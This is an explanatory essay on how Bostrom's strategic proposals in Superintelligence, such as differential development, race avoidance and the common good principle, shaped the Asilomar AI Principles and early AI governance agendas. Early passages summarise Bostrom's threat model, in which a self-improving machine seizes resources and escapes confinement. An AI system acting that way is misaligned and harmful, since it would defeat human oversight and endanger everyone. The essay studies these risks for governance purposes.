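# How the strategic proposals in Bostrom's Superintelligence were taken up in AI governance

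## What the book proposed

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about what may follow if people build superintelligent machines. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, when he wrote the book. Most of it concerns how such an intellect might come about and whether anyone could control it. He makes three strategic proposals near the end, chiefly in chapter 14, "The strategic picture": develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, collaborate so that rivals do not cut safety work in a race, and build superintelligence only for the benefit of everyone.

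Similar ideas later appeared in AI governance, the study and design of norms, policies and institutions for developing and using advanced AI. The Asilomar Principles of 2017 include a rule about superintelligence and the common good. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Judging whether the book influenced these documents requires knowing exactly what Bostrom proposed and how much of it was new in 2014.

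The proposals rest on a pessimistic argument, which a handout from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lays out. A machine that can improve itself could acquire the means to control the Earth's resources, including people. Its intelligence does not determine its goals, but more resources would probably help it achieve them whatever they are, so it would have a reason to take them. Human extinction is therefore a plausible default outcome. Bostrom doubts that anyone could keep such a machine confined for long, and concludes that its designers must get its goals right in advance. He calls keeping a superintelligence in check the control problem, which was unsolved when he wrote. Much of his strategic advice is about making sure that work gets more time and care.

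### Protective technologies first

Before recommending ways to steer technology, Bostrom addresses the view that steering is futile. Scientists often say that blocking research achieves nothing because someone will develop any feasible technology. He notes that people almost never raise this objection to funding increases, although it should apply there too, since the extra money is wasted if others would do the work anyway. Researchers' self-interest may explain the double standard, and so may national interest. If a technology brings a small benefit to the country that develops it but a larger harm to the whole world, a country that expects the harm whatever it does may as well take the benefit.

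Bostrom is willing to grant the objectors that, as long as research does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can offer. He calls this the technological completion conjecture. But he argues that funding decisions can still affect when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that these things matter.

From this he draws the principle of differential technological development, which is to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", especially those that raise existential risk, and to "accelerate the development of beneficial technologies", especially those that lower it. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. On this view, a policy should be judged by how much of a head start it gives desired technologies over undesired ones.

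The principle was twelve years old by then. Bostrom had introduced the term in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, where he argued that governments can rarely enforce a ban on a commercially attractive technology completely. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with self-replicating nanobots a single breach could be fatal. Governments can, however, influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. In nanotechnology, he wanted defensive systems in place before many independent powers could attack. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He considered advances that helped attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a country "we identify as responsible" made them, in which case he welcomed the added superiority over potential enemies.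 He had presented an earlier version in 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology, and most of the worked examples come from that field. A later author who writes about putting defence before offence may therefore be drawing on the book, the paper, or the older discussion around them.

The preferred order of arrival applies the principle to technologies that are both dangerous and protective. Bostrom's example is superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology. A well-built superintelligence could reduce the risks of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. If superintelligence comes first, humanity faces its risks, but if nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces the risks of nanotechnology and then those of superintelligence. There could therefore be a case for speeding up superintelligence even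 if it is the most dangerous technology of all.

In 2002 Bostrom accepted the argument for haste and wrote that getting superintelligence early was desirable. By 2014 he leaned the other way. The argument assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives, and he now gave reasons to think that the risk would fall over several decades. Researchers had only recently recognised the control problem, and most of the best ideas about it were less than about ten years old. With more time, people might also get better at cooperating and at thinking about remote dangers. He distinguished risks that build up the longer a situation lasts, like the chance of an asteroid strike, from risks that come from a single transition, like crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. He thought the first kind was currently low, so a ten-year delay would add little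 to it and could leave humanity much better prepared for the transition.

This preference for patience rests on a moral assumption that Bostrom calls the impersonal perspective, which counts future people equally with those alive now. If one considers only what is good for people who already exist, there is more reason to want speed, because nearly all of them will be dead within a century unless some radical technology saves them. Bostrom makes this point himself under the heading "The person-affecting perspective favors speed".

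A further difficulty is what Bostrom calls technology coupling, where work on one technology has a robust tendency to bring about another, either as a necessary precursor or as an obvious next step. His main example is whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular human brain into software. Someone might favour emulations over artificial intelligence because they expect a copied person to keep human motives. But emulation research would also teach engineers a great deal about how brains compute, which they could use to build "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates parts of the brain without reproducing anyone's mind or motives. *Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 post from an online reading group that worked through the book section by section, summarises the worry that people who try to build emulations may get neuromorphic AI, which would probably be bad. Even if they succeeded in building emulations,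 a second transition, from emulations to AI proper, would still be to come and would add its own risk to that of the first. Coupling makes differential development much harder to apply than it sounds, because anyone who wants to speed up a safe technology must also know what else the same research will speed up.

### Racing and collaborating

In Bostrom's sense, a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if there is no actual rival. He observes that the Allies probably built the atomic bomb as fast as they did because they mistakenly feared that Germany was close to having one.

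In an AI race, the fear of losing would lead teams to neglect safety. A team can't use the same resources for both precautions and reaching the goal, so if it suspects that its rivals are skimping on safety, it has a reason to skimp too. The rivals can respond in the same way until everyone is taking very large risks, even though they all stand to lose if the winner's machine runs out of control. Bostrom used a simple game-theoretic model to support his argument that the extent of this depends on how close the race is, how many teams take part, how much ability and luck matter, and how far the teams share the same aims. He thought at least a mild race was likely and a severe one was possible. A country that saw a rival pulling ahead and expected the winner to take everything might also be tempted to attack.

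Bostrom considers collaboration as the remedy. *Superintelligence 28*, the reading group's March 2015 post on this part of the chapter, lists five benefits he expects from it. Projects that did not fear one another would invest more in safety. AI would progress more slowly, allowing more considered responses. Conflict over the race itself would do less damage, and teams would share more of their ideas about safety. The outcome would also be fairer, which he favours for both prudential and moral reasons.

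Bostrom is hopeful that the gains could be shared fairly. A second billion dollars usually adds less to a person's life than the first, so rivals should find it fairly easy to settle for a share of an enormous prize instead of gambling on the whole. But he notes that future wealth might buy things people don't tire of so quickly, such as extra years of life, which would make a share less attractive.

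Bostrom also does not assume that collaboration before superintelligence will continue afterward. If the likely outcome is a "singleton", a world with a single decision-making agency at the top, bitter rivalry beforehand might end with one winner in charge of everything, and so with a highly coordinated world. Early collaboration might prevent that outcome. Early collaboration could therefore make later collaboration either more or less likely, so the fifth benefit in particular is less certain than it appears in a list of advantages.

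The most ambitious form of collaboration would be a joint international project. Bostrom thinks it might need nearly infeasible security, including almost complete isolation from the outside world. One software developer who commented on the post thought this plan would produce late and buggy software. He suggested a small core team in one place, with outside teams monitoring its work and looking for flaws. The checking would then be shared but not the construction, and it is unclear how many of the five benefits need more than shared checking.

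Bostrom wants commitments made early, while nobody knows who will lead, because a government or firm that could still win or lose has reason to accept terms tolerable in either case. Once a leader emerges, it has something to give up and less reason to sign. But early on, few people take superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate over it, and a formal joint programme might speed up AI, which he would rather see arrive later. He therefore settles on a moral norm, which needs no formal agreement at the start and does not speed up AI.

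The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit that convened conferences on AI in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in 2017, has published the same case for acting early. In an FLI piece on the common good principle, a speaker argues for laying down principles "before we know who the winners and losers are", while nobody has a strong selfish interest in flouting them. A commenter in the reading group wrote that everyone would support such a principle in advance, but that any party that gained an advantage would be unlikely to share it. I think both can be right, because not knowing who will win makes it easy to agree on a principle but doesn't by itself make anyone keep to it later.

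### The common good principle

Bostrom proposes the common good principle as a norm. It requires that people develop superintelligence to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and "only for the benefit of all of humanity". He admits that the wording is vague. He thinks it may be enough to start with, but that somebody will eventually have to turn it into specific requirements that others can verify. Responsible individuals and organisations would adopt the norm voluntarily, a wider circle would follow, and eventually governments could write it into law and treaties. Starting early gives the norm more time to become established.

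Bostrom holds that a company working for its shareholders can still satisfy "only for the benefit of all", and he proposes a windfall clause to reconcile the two. A firm would promise in advance to distribute profits above a very high ceiling (he suggests a trillion dollars a year) to all of humanity, evenly or by some other universal moral standard. Shareholders would receive profits below the ceiling as usual. He also offers a version for states, in which a country whose output exceeded, say, 90 per cent of world output would distribute the excess evenly to all.

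The clause is attractive because the promise costs firms almost nothing today. Any given firm is extremely unlikely to reach a trillion dollars in annual profit, and managers and investors ordinarily ignore such remote possibilities. If many firms made the promise, humanity would have a valuable guarantee that most of the gains from superintelligence would be shared, "insofar as the commitments could be trusted", as Bostrom adds. That qualification matters because the promise is easy to make while payment is improbable, but a firm that did owe the money would be richer than any before it and would have every reason to look for a way out. Later writers worked on the legal side of the idea, but this tension is already present in Bostrom's original two paragraphs.

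### Brundage's objections

Some of the best early criticism came from Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University. *Superintelligence 28* includes his comments in full. He agreed with much of the chapter but disputed its assumptions about the technology.

Brundage noted that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on AI improving fast once it starts, which requires low "recalcitrance", Bostrom's term for how strongly a system resists efforts to improve it. A highly secretive international project makes sense if a sudden leap is coming, but much less sense if building AI is a long, incremental process. Brundage did not claim to know which would happen, but he thought strategists should say what they recommend in each case. The objection has less force against a common norm about who should benefit, which seems as reasonable if progress is slow as if it is fast.

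He also doubted that safety and capability can be separated as neatly as the race model requires. He thought an AI arms race was already under way, driven by firms, by governments concerned with national security, and by mixtures of the two. But a company in that race might have selfish reasons to invest in safety. Near-term safety problems may matter to its business, customers may reward ethical firms, and many AI researchers may care about safety anyway; he cited the number and quality of researchers who had signed an open letter from FLI. If the field moved towards systems that work with people over long periods, a safer system might be a better one. He asked whether researchers had incentives to demonstrate anything besides capability in their papers. He saw the model as useful for probing assumptions and prompting richer models.

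A reader argued in the comments that most of what policy can achieve lies in cases where incentives are unhelpful, so the existence of helpful incentives should not draw attention away from those cases. That is sound advice about where to work, but it does not answer Brundage's empirical question, since people have to know where incentives conflict before they can concentrate there.

Brundage's remaining objection is that "AI" is too broad a category for strategy. Researchers can model systems on ideal rationality, humans, animals or something else, and some of these approaches may call for urgent cooperation while others do not. He therefore asked for more thought about differential technological development *within* AI. This amends Bostrom's proposal more than it rebuts it. Bostrom's main examples compare whole technologies (superintelligence with nanotechnology, or emulation with AI),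 and Brundage wanted different kinds of AI research compared in the same way.

### What would show uptake

Bostrom wrote that once a recommendation enters public debate, it will be "ignored, misunderstood, distorted, or appropriated for various conflicting purposes", and that the result may bear little relation to what its author intended. The same problem affects any attempt to trace how others used his own proposals. The evidence for such use comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest: similar wording, citation, a participant's statement, and a decision that would otherwise have gone differently.

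A changed decision is the strongest evidence of uptake because it shows that the proposal affected what people did. It is also the hardest to establish, since one needs some idea of what they would have done without the book. An earlier plan that they dropped might show this, as might the behaviour of similar people who had never come across the book. Giving up a lead over a rival for the sake of safety would be much better evidence than signing a windfall clause at no cost, if one could show that Bostrom's argument was the reason.

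In an interview, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe, who had been an intern at FHI in 2018, says that the phrase "windfall clause" comes from Bostrom's book. He adds that people at FHI had been excited about the idea for a while without doing much with it. His account shows the idea spreading among colleagues at Bostrom's own institute, which is easier than spreading to a government or a rival laboratory.

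A citation is weaker evidence, because it shows only that an author knew of the book, or at least wanted readers to connect the two. The Future of Life Institute piece on the common good principle credits Bostrom with making "the same point" about acting before anyone knows who will lead. This shows that the speaker agreed with Bostrom, but not whether the speaker learned the point from him.

Similar wording alone is the weakest evidence of the book's influence, because it can arise in many other ways. The phrase may have an older source. Bostrom's own *Existential Risks*, published twelve years before the book, already contained differential technological development and a call for an international security system that could prevent arms races. Two writers in the same circle may also have picked up an expression in conversation, or they may have reached it independently, which is easy when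 the idea is general. For example, a declaration that superintelligence should benefit everyone need not derive from Bostrom, since few people would publicly propose that it benefit only a handful of shareholders. An unusual and specific expression such as "windfall clause" is much better evidence.

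## The wording of the 2017 Asilomar Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to the Asilomar conference grounds in California, where they agreed on 23 principles for developing AI. FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Only number 23, headed "Common Good", mentions superintelligence. Its phrases correspond closely to those in Bostrom's common good principle.

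| | Bostrom, 2014 | Principle 23, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | "Superintelligence should be developed only" | "Superintelligence should only be developed" |
| Who benefits | "for the benefit of all of humanity" | "for the benefit of all humanity" |
| Which values | "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" | the same words |
| Who may not be the sole beneficiary | (nothing) | "rather than one state or organization" |

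Principle 23 repeats every word of Bostrom's 21-word sentence, as given in *Superintelligence 28*, except one "of". The drafters put the ethical ideals before the benefit to humanity, then added six words. FLI published the sentence without crediting anyone.

Two people might independently write that superintelligence should benefit everyone, but they are much less likely to both require "the service of widely shared ethical ideals" in the same sentence. Shared wording is usually weak evidence of borrowing, but here it is strong enough to show that somebody took the sentence from Bostrom, though not how. A drafter may have copied it from the book, Bostrom may have suggested it himself, or the organisers may have found it in another report that had borrowed it.

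The six added words, "rather than one state or organization", make the principle a little stricter. Under Bostrom's version, a company that adopts a windfall clause can work for its shareholders and still comply. This is less clear under principle 23, since such a company is working for one organisation. On a more lenient reading, "rather than" excludes only those who keep everything for themselves. Either way, the principle covers who benefits, so a single firm or government could develop superintelligence alone without breaking it. The Asilomar Principles do not include the windfall clause.

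### Older language about benefiting everyone

Diplomats were using similar language half a century earlier. Under Article I of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the exploration and use of space must be "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries" and are "the province of all mankind". Article II forbids states to claim territory there. The circumstances were similar too. A few countries had a powerful new capability, and governments agreed on a rule before anyone could take much advantage of it.

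The six added words, "rather than one state or organization", are closer to the treaty's ban on national claims than to anything in Bostrom's sentence. Whoever added them could have had that tradition in mind, and so could Bostrom when he wrote about the benefit of all humanity. But the treaty has no counterpart to "widely shared ethical ideals", and the beneficiaries in Article I are countries, whereas Bostrom's sentence and principle 23 refer to humanity as a whole. The general idea of principle 23 could therefore have come from older language, but only Bostrom's sentence accounts for its wording.

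The drafters used similar language in two principles about AI in general. Under principle 14, AI should benefit "as many people as possible", and under principle 15 the prosperity it creates should be "shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Neither includes the clause about ethical ideals or anything else specific to Bostrom, so the older tradition is enough to explain both.

### Races, weapons and prosperity

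Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", states that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". This is Bostrom's reasoning about races in brief, but the two texts share no distinctive phrase, and a drafter who knew the history of nuclear weapons could have reached the same idea without the book. The principle also applies to every AI system, whereas Bostrom was chiefly worried about a contest whose winner might take everything. Of the five benefits he expected from collaboration, it includes only the safety of the work. It does not mention slower progress or call for a joint project.

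Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher who attended the conference, told Conn (2017), in *Joshua Greene Interview*, that cutting corners on safety is "really just an act of selfishness". He thought people would race at the expense of safety only if they expected a disproportionate share of the benefits. In Bostrom's model, however, even well-meaning people may cut corners if they distrust a rival. On Greene's account, each team could satisfy principle 5 by behaving decently. Bostrom's account gives a better reason for the word "cooperate", because it implies that no team could safely satisfy the principle alone.

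Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, doubted that cooperation would come easily. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said he would fold principle 5 into principle 4, which calls for a research culture of "cooperation, trust, and transparency". He argued that the culture has to come first and that AI has no single community in which to build it. Programmers, roboticists and data scientists don't have the shared training, licence or professional code that doctors and lawyers have. In *Susan Schneider Interview* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher Susan Schneider called principle 4 "a nice ideal" that some organisations, including governments, may not follow, though she still thought it important to set out the guidelines.

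Principle 18, "AI Arms Race", concerns only lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, said in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) that he supported it because he thought militaries were already in this race and would field "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians. That is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's worry, which is about machines that are too capable. Opposition to autonomous weapons also had its own history, including an open letter in 2015. Counting the phrase "arms race" in policy documents as a sign of Bostrom's influence would therefore wrongly include this principle.

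Principle 15 sets a goal of shared prosperity but no mechanism for reaching it. Unlike a windfall clause, it doesn't specify who pays or a threshold for payment. Bill Hibbard's *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) points out that sharing could therefore mean subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs and enormous wealth for the owners of large AI systems.

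Some supporters of sharing had different reasons from Bostrom's. The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio argued in the FLI article that people are more likely to misuse AI in a violent and unequal society, so a more equal one would be safer. Bostrom had argued that sharing was fair and that rivals should be content with part of an enormous prize.

### The missing proposal

The 23 principles do not include differential technological development. None addresses the order in which technologies should arrive or recommends slowing the development of a dangerous one.

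The closest match to Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is principle 2, under which investments in AI "should be accompanied by funding for research on ensuring its beneficial use". Its suggested research questions include how to make systems robust and what values they should have. This resembles the half of Bostrom's principle about speeding up protective work. But "accompanied" means at the same time, and Bostrom wanted protective technologies to arrive first. A funder could satisfy principle 2 by increasing spending on capability and safety together, even if safety never began to catch up with capability.

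Principle 22 comes closer to the other half of Bostrom's advice, which is to delay dangerous technologies. It calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that might rapidly increase their quality or number. This sets a condition on how people build such systems, but not on when. Principle 21 calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". Existential risk was the subject of Bostrom's 2002 paper, so the principle reflects his earlier work more than the book's strategic advice, and it does not involve delaying anything.

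### How the organisers made the list

According to the Future of Life Institute article, the organisers began by reviewing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI. They compiled a long list of views about managing the technology, then shortened it by looking for overlaps. Before the conference they surveyed attendees and revised the list heavily in response. Small groups at Asilomar then discussed the principles, added several new ones, improved others, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle. In a final survey, the organisers asked everyone present how far they supported each version, and kept only those that at least 90 per cent supported.

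FLI's article does not include the earlier drafts or the competing versions. Those could show whether Bostrom's sentence was in the organisers' first list or came from a discussion group, and when somebody added the six words. The surveys show that nearly everyone at the meeting could accept principle 23, but they do not show who introduced it.

Lin compared the Asilomar Principles to a "meta-analysis" of recent proposals. He mentioned Stanford, the White House and the IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards, among the groups that had already published principles. The comparison fits most of the list, much of which covers matters such as privacy, legal responsibility and human control that other groups were discussing independently of Bostrom.

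Starting from overlaps and requiring 90 per cent agreement favours principles that almost nobody objects to. FLI's attendance list for the conference has about 160 names. If everyone on it answered the last survey, 17 opponents could have blocked a principle. Many attendees worked at companies developing AI, so the threshold might explain why the principles include a sentence about the common good but nothing about slowing dangerous technologies. This is a guess, and perhaps nobody proposed a principle about slowing them.

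### Bostrom at the conference

Bostrom took a prominent part in the meeting. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists him as a speaker on governance and ethics at the workshop for FLI's grant-holders that preceded the main conference. On the Saturday afternoon he spoke again, in a session on superintelligence, and then sat on a nine-person panel with Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others. He was not on the seven-member scientific organising committee or among the local organisers. The organisers had already drafted and revised the list by that Saturday, so his Saturday talk cannot have been the source of the first version, though it could have influenced the discussion of later ones.

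In his slides from that week, *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom (2017) considered how openly developers should share their work. He argued that openness shrinks the front-runner's lead, which might be a couple of years with little openness, a few months with a lot, and nothing with complete openness. A smaller lead makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits. But a developer with no lead cannot stop to make its AI safe if that takes substantial extra work after the AI is finished. Bostrom wrote "doom" beside this possibility and beside another that raises the same problem, in which safe operation at first makes a system perform worse.

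He therefore recommended openness for the time being, while preparing for a more collaborative approach later. Trusted leading groups should coordinate their research or, ideally, pool it. They should become able to withhold science and algorithms until it was safe to share them, and should "credibly commit to sharing benefits and influence".

Bostrom's slides state the book's proposals on collaboration more definitely, and the Asilomar Principles include only part of them. Principle 4 calls for transparency without Bostrom's provision for withholding results. Principle 23 covers benefits but not influence, so a single government could comply with it by distributing the gains generously while keeping all the power. If Bostrom had drafted the list himself, it would probably look more like his slides.

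The institutions involved described their roles differently. The Future of Humanity Institute published a short account of the conference that summarised the talks by Bostrom and two colleagues and mentioned that a number of AI researchers had signed the principles. The institute did not claim to have helped write them. In *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference*, the executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a similar institute, said he was delighted that the centre's researchers and advisers had "helped develop and agree them". If the Future of Humanity Institute had supplied the most ambitious sentence in the list, it might have been expected to say so, but its silence is weak evidence, especially in a news item of a few paragraphs.

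### Greene on committing early

FLI followed up the principles with a series of articles and interviews. The clearest link to the book is in the interview with Greene, who credited Bostrom with the case for settling the rules early. Greene called the common good principle itself "fairly straightforward", but he valued getting people to expect that AI would be a shared resource, as many already regard the atmosphere or clean water, before a particular company or country had a reason to disagree.

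Greene traces the argument to the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. Both used the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. A fair outcome is one they would choose under those conditions. Greene adds that in 2017 the veil was partly real, because nobody knew which firm or country would develop superintelligence first.

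A moral philosopher who knew Rawls could arrive at this argument without Bostrom's book. The interview also appeared in July 2017, six months after the conference, so it shows how one participant later defended principle 23 but not why the drafters included it.

### Objections at the time

Early in 2017 Gizmodo reported that the principles had nearly 2,300 signatures, 880 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The total has since reached 5,720, which the California Legislature's *CA ACR96*, a resolution that reprints the principles, divides into 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others. But people signed the list as a whole, and some had reservations about particular principles.

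Principle 19 advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it as a scientist, but it bothered him because he took it to imply that superhuman AI might arrive very soon and that people should be worrying about it. He thought this was a distraction from larger and nearer problems. He was much more worried about job loss, and about terrorists using AI to kill people, than about an AI system deciding to kill people on its own.

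FLI printed a contrary view directly beneath Weld's. Roman Yampolskiy, who runs a cyber security laboratory at the University of Louisville, noted that cryptographers routinely plan for the worst case. He thought AI safety researchers should likewise assume that AI will become as capable as possible, because no harm is done if they turn out to be wrong. This doesn't really answer Weld, who complained that attention is limited and that time spent on remote dangers is taken from present ones. Preparing for the worst case is harmless only if it takes up little of that time and attention. Weld's objection is to the emphasis of the longer-term principles, so one can share it and still accept that superintelligence, if it ever comes, should benefit everyone.

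Other critics asked what the principles would require in practice. Lin called principle 23 perhaps "the most ambitious of all" and said the difficulty would be finding the common set of ethical values it presupposes. If there is none, somebody has to decide whose ethics to follow, and everyone will recommend their own. The drafters took the phrase he was criticising from Bostrom, who had also admitted that it was vague. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the organisers, defended vagueness as an advantage at this stage. He told Gizmodo, about the principle on beneficial intelligence, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways". Bostrom, however, had wanted somebody to turn his norm into requirements that others could check. Gizmodo noted that the Asilomar list had no provision for updates or enforcement, so developers who violated it would face no consequences. Lin thought that norms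 could still have some force, and gave the example of the United States, which had not signed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but abided by it.

Hibbard refused to sign the principles. Principles 7 and 8 call for explanations when an AI system causes harm or takes part in a judicial decision, which he considered much too narrow. He argued that developers should have to disclose the purpose and workings of every advanced system, because people will not be able to perceive much of what these systems do to them. Otherwise the public would have to trust a technological elite to interpret ambiguous principles reasonably, and he thought history gave little reason for such trust. He also objected that principle 18 left out economic and political arms races, in which companies and parties would use AI to get rich or to manipulate opinion.

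Hibbard anticipated the objection that disclosure would help malicious people build dangerous AI. He answered that data is a bigger obstacle for them than algorithms, citing Andrew Ng of the Chinese technology company Baidu, who had said that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so. He added that governments could detect secret projects by their use of computing power and electricity. Hibbard treated a year's lead as too small to matter, but Bostrom's slides from a few weeks earlier imply that a lead of that size might allow a careful developer to finish the safety work. Whether Hibbard's demand is wise therefore depends partly on how long that work takes, which neither of them could know.

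Hibbard had attended FLI's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico but not the one at Asilomar. He remarked that, if invited, he or either of two colleagues who shared his view could have argued for a stronger transparency principle. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) later developed this into a criticism of the whole process. It compares FLI's process with the 1975 meeting at the same site, where about 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, discussed safety rules for research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). Scientists, ethicists and officials who reviewed that model 25 years later concluded that it was no longer appropriate, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Blue and Hogan think FLI repeated the mistake by letting technology developers set the terms of debate.

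They also see the principles as a way to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a leading moral priority, and they trace that view to "Bostrom's concept of effective altruism". But effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, did not originate with Bostrom. They put attendance at over 1,000, more than six times the number of names on FLI's own list. Their paper is therefore a poor guide to Bostrom's influence on the principles, but these errors do not weaken its complaint about who was invited, and the smaller attendance, if anything, strengthens it.

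## What the first research agendas cite and take over

The Asilomar Principles concern how developers should behave. Four documents from 2015 to 2018 made early proposals for what researchers should study. Bostrom wrote or co-wrote two of them, and a colleague at his institute wrote a third. His ideas are therefore easy to find in these documents, but it is harder to show that anyone outside his circle had taken up those ideas.

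### The 2015 priorities and grants

FLI published the first of the four documents with an open letter in January 2015, after its conference in Puerto Rico. AI safety was still a slightly disreputable subject. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who wrote the last of the four, repeated a story in an interview about a PhD supervisor and student who ran into each other at the conference, neither having realised that the other was interested in AI safety (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*).

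*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, divides the work into economics, law and ethics, and computer science. The economic questions concern jobs and inequality, and the legal ones include self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The computer science questions concern how to build systems that behave as intended, resist attack and stay under human control. The paper takes up the control problem but largely leaves out the strategy, with no section on races between developers, the order in which technologies should arrive, or the distribution of gains from superintelligence.

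Encouraging safety research follows the part of differential technological development that calls for speeding up protective technologies. But anyone worried about unreliable software would encourage it too, so this is weak evidence that Bostrom's principle motivated the document.

FLI's grants came closer to Bostrom's strategic interests. In 2015 it awarded 37 projects about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI policy. This shows that FLI expected useful work from him, but it doesn't show that FLI had adopted his proposals.

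### Openness and the race

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats the trade-off in his Asilomar slides more fully. He considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, because their effects differ. Sharing safety techniques and goals looks beneficial on almost any view. Sharing source code and science is probably beneficial in the short term, but when advanced AI is near, it could make the race to build it closer, as his slides describe.

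The paper mainly concerns the second of the book's three proposals. Bostrom assumes that a race is possible and considers how openness would affect it. His conclusions also fit the first proposal, since a laboratory that publishes its safety techniques but withholds its most capable algorithms gives protective work a head start. As in the book, whether openness is desirable depends partly on how much weight future people are given.

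### The vector field

Bostrom next looked for policies that people with very different values could accept. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume that superintelligence may arrive this century and ask what good policy would then look like. They wrote the first version in 2016, and all three belonged to FHI's AI governance programme. They thank FLI for part of the funding.

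They call their method a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a political outlook, and its arrow shows how the prospect of superintelligence should change the policies of someone who holds that outlook. They therefore don't need to decide which outlook is correct.

The main example is economic equality. Someone who thinks governments should give equality a weight of *X* today should favor a weight of *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) under the special circumstances *Y* that superintelligence would bring. The function *f* might add the same amount to everyone's *X* or be more complicated, because some kinds of inequality could stop mattering while others became worse.

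The paper illustrates this with a guaranteed income. According to its calculations, 5 per cent of world output would give every person $40,000 a year and excellent health care if the economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which is about six doublings. A socialist and a libertarian would still disagree about redistribution in such a world, but both should find a guaranteed income more attractive than they do now, because it would provide more, take a smaller share of output, and do less damage by discouraging people from working.

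The approach works only if the arrows form a pattern. If superintelligence had unrelated implications for every ideology, *f* would be only a "lookup table", and the authors would have to argue for one set of values. The authors also exclude advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. If new circumstances gave each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other, "attack more" would fit the pattern but be bad for both.

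The method produces a list of desiderata, or desirable features of policy. One of them, "expeditious progress", includes developing AI quickly enough for people to enjoy the benefits soon. It shows how much a change of method can alter Bostrom's advice, since in the book he had leaned towards patience on the assumption that future people count equally. The vector field has to cover actors who don't share that assumption, and many people care a great deal about their own survival and their families'. The authors write that, for these people, the value of a path to superintelligence may depend on whether it comes soon enough to save their lives. But they note that a self-interested person who cared little about years far in the future might want superintelligence postponed until they were close to death, since its arrival might briefly raise the risk to everyone.

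"Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI" does not mention differential technological development by name. Its closest equivalent to the part about delaying dangerous technologies is "conditional stabilization", which applies only if a failure of global coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe. In that case, somebody should be able to prevent the catastrophe in time, perhaps by setting up a singleton, monitoring the whole world closely, or suppressing dangerous technology and knowledge.

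They keep the race dynamic from the second proposal, but cite the formal model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman for it, not the book. As remedies they suggest better global institutions, stronger norms of cooperation, and possibly favouring paths that give one actor enough of an advantage to stabilise the world by itself. That last suggestion is very different from an agreement among rival teams not to cut corners.

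### From the common good to universal benefit

The 2016 paper develops both parts of Bostrom's common good principle. The part about benefiting all of humanity becomes "universal benefit," under which everyone alive when superintelligence arrives, and anyone else it could harm, should receive some share of the gains.

The paper justifies this as compensation for risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be exposed to the danger of superintelligence along with everyone else. Fairness therefore requires that she receive a proportionate share of the benefits if it goes well. Developers could not compensate her after a catastrophe that killed her, so they would have to arrange the compensation beforehand. This argument makes the earlier principle more precise about who should benefit and why, but leaves open how much each person should get.

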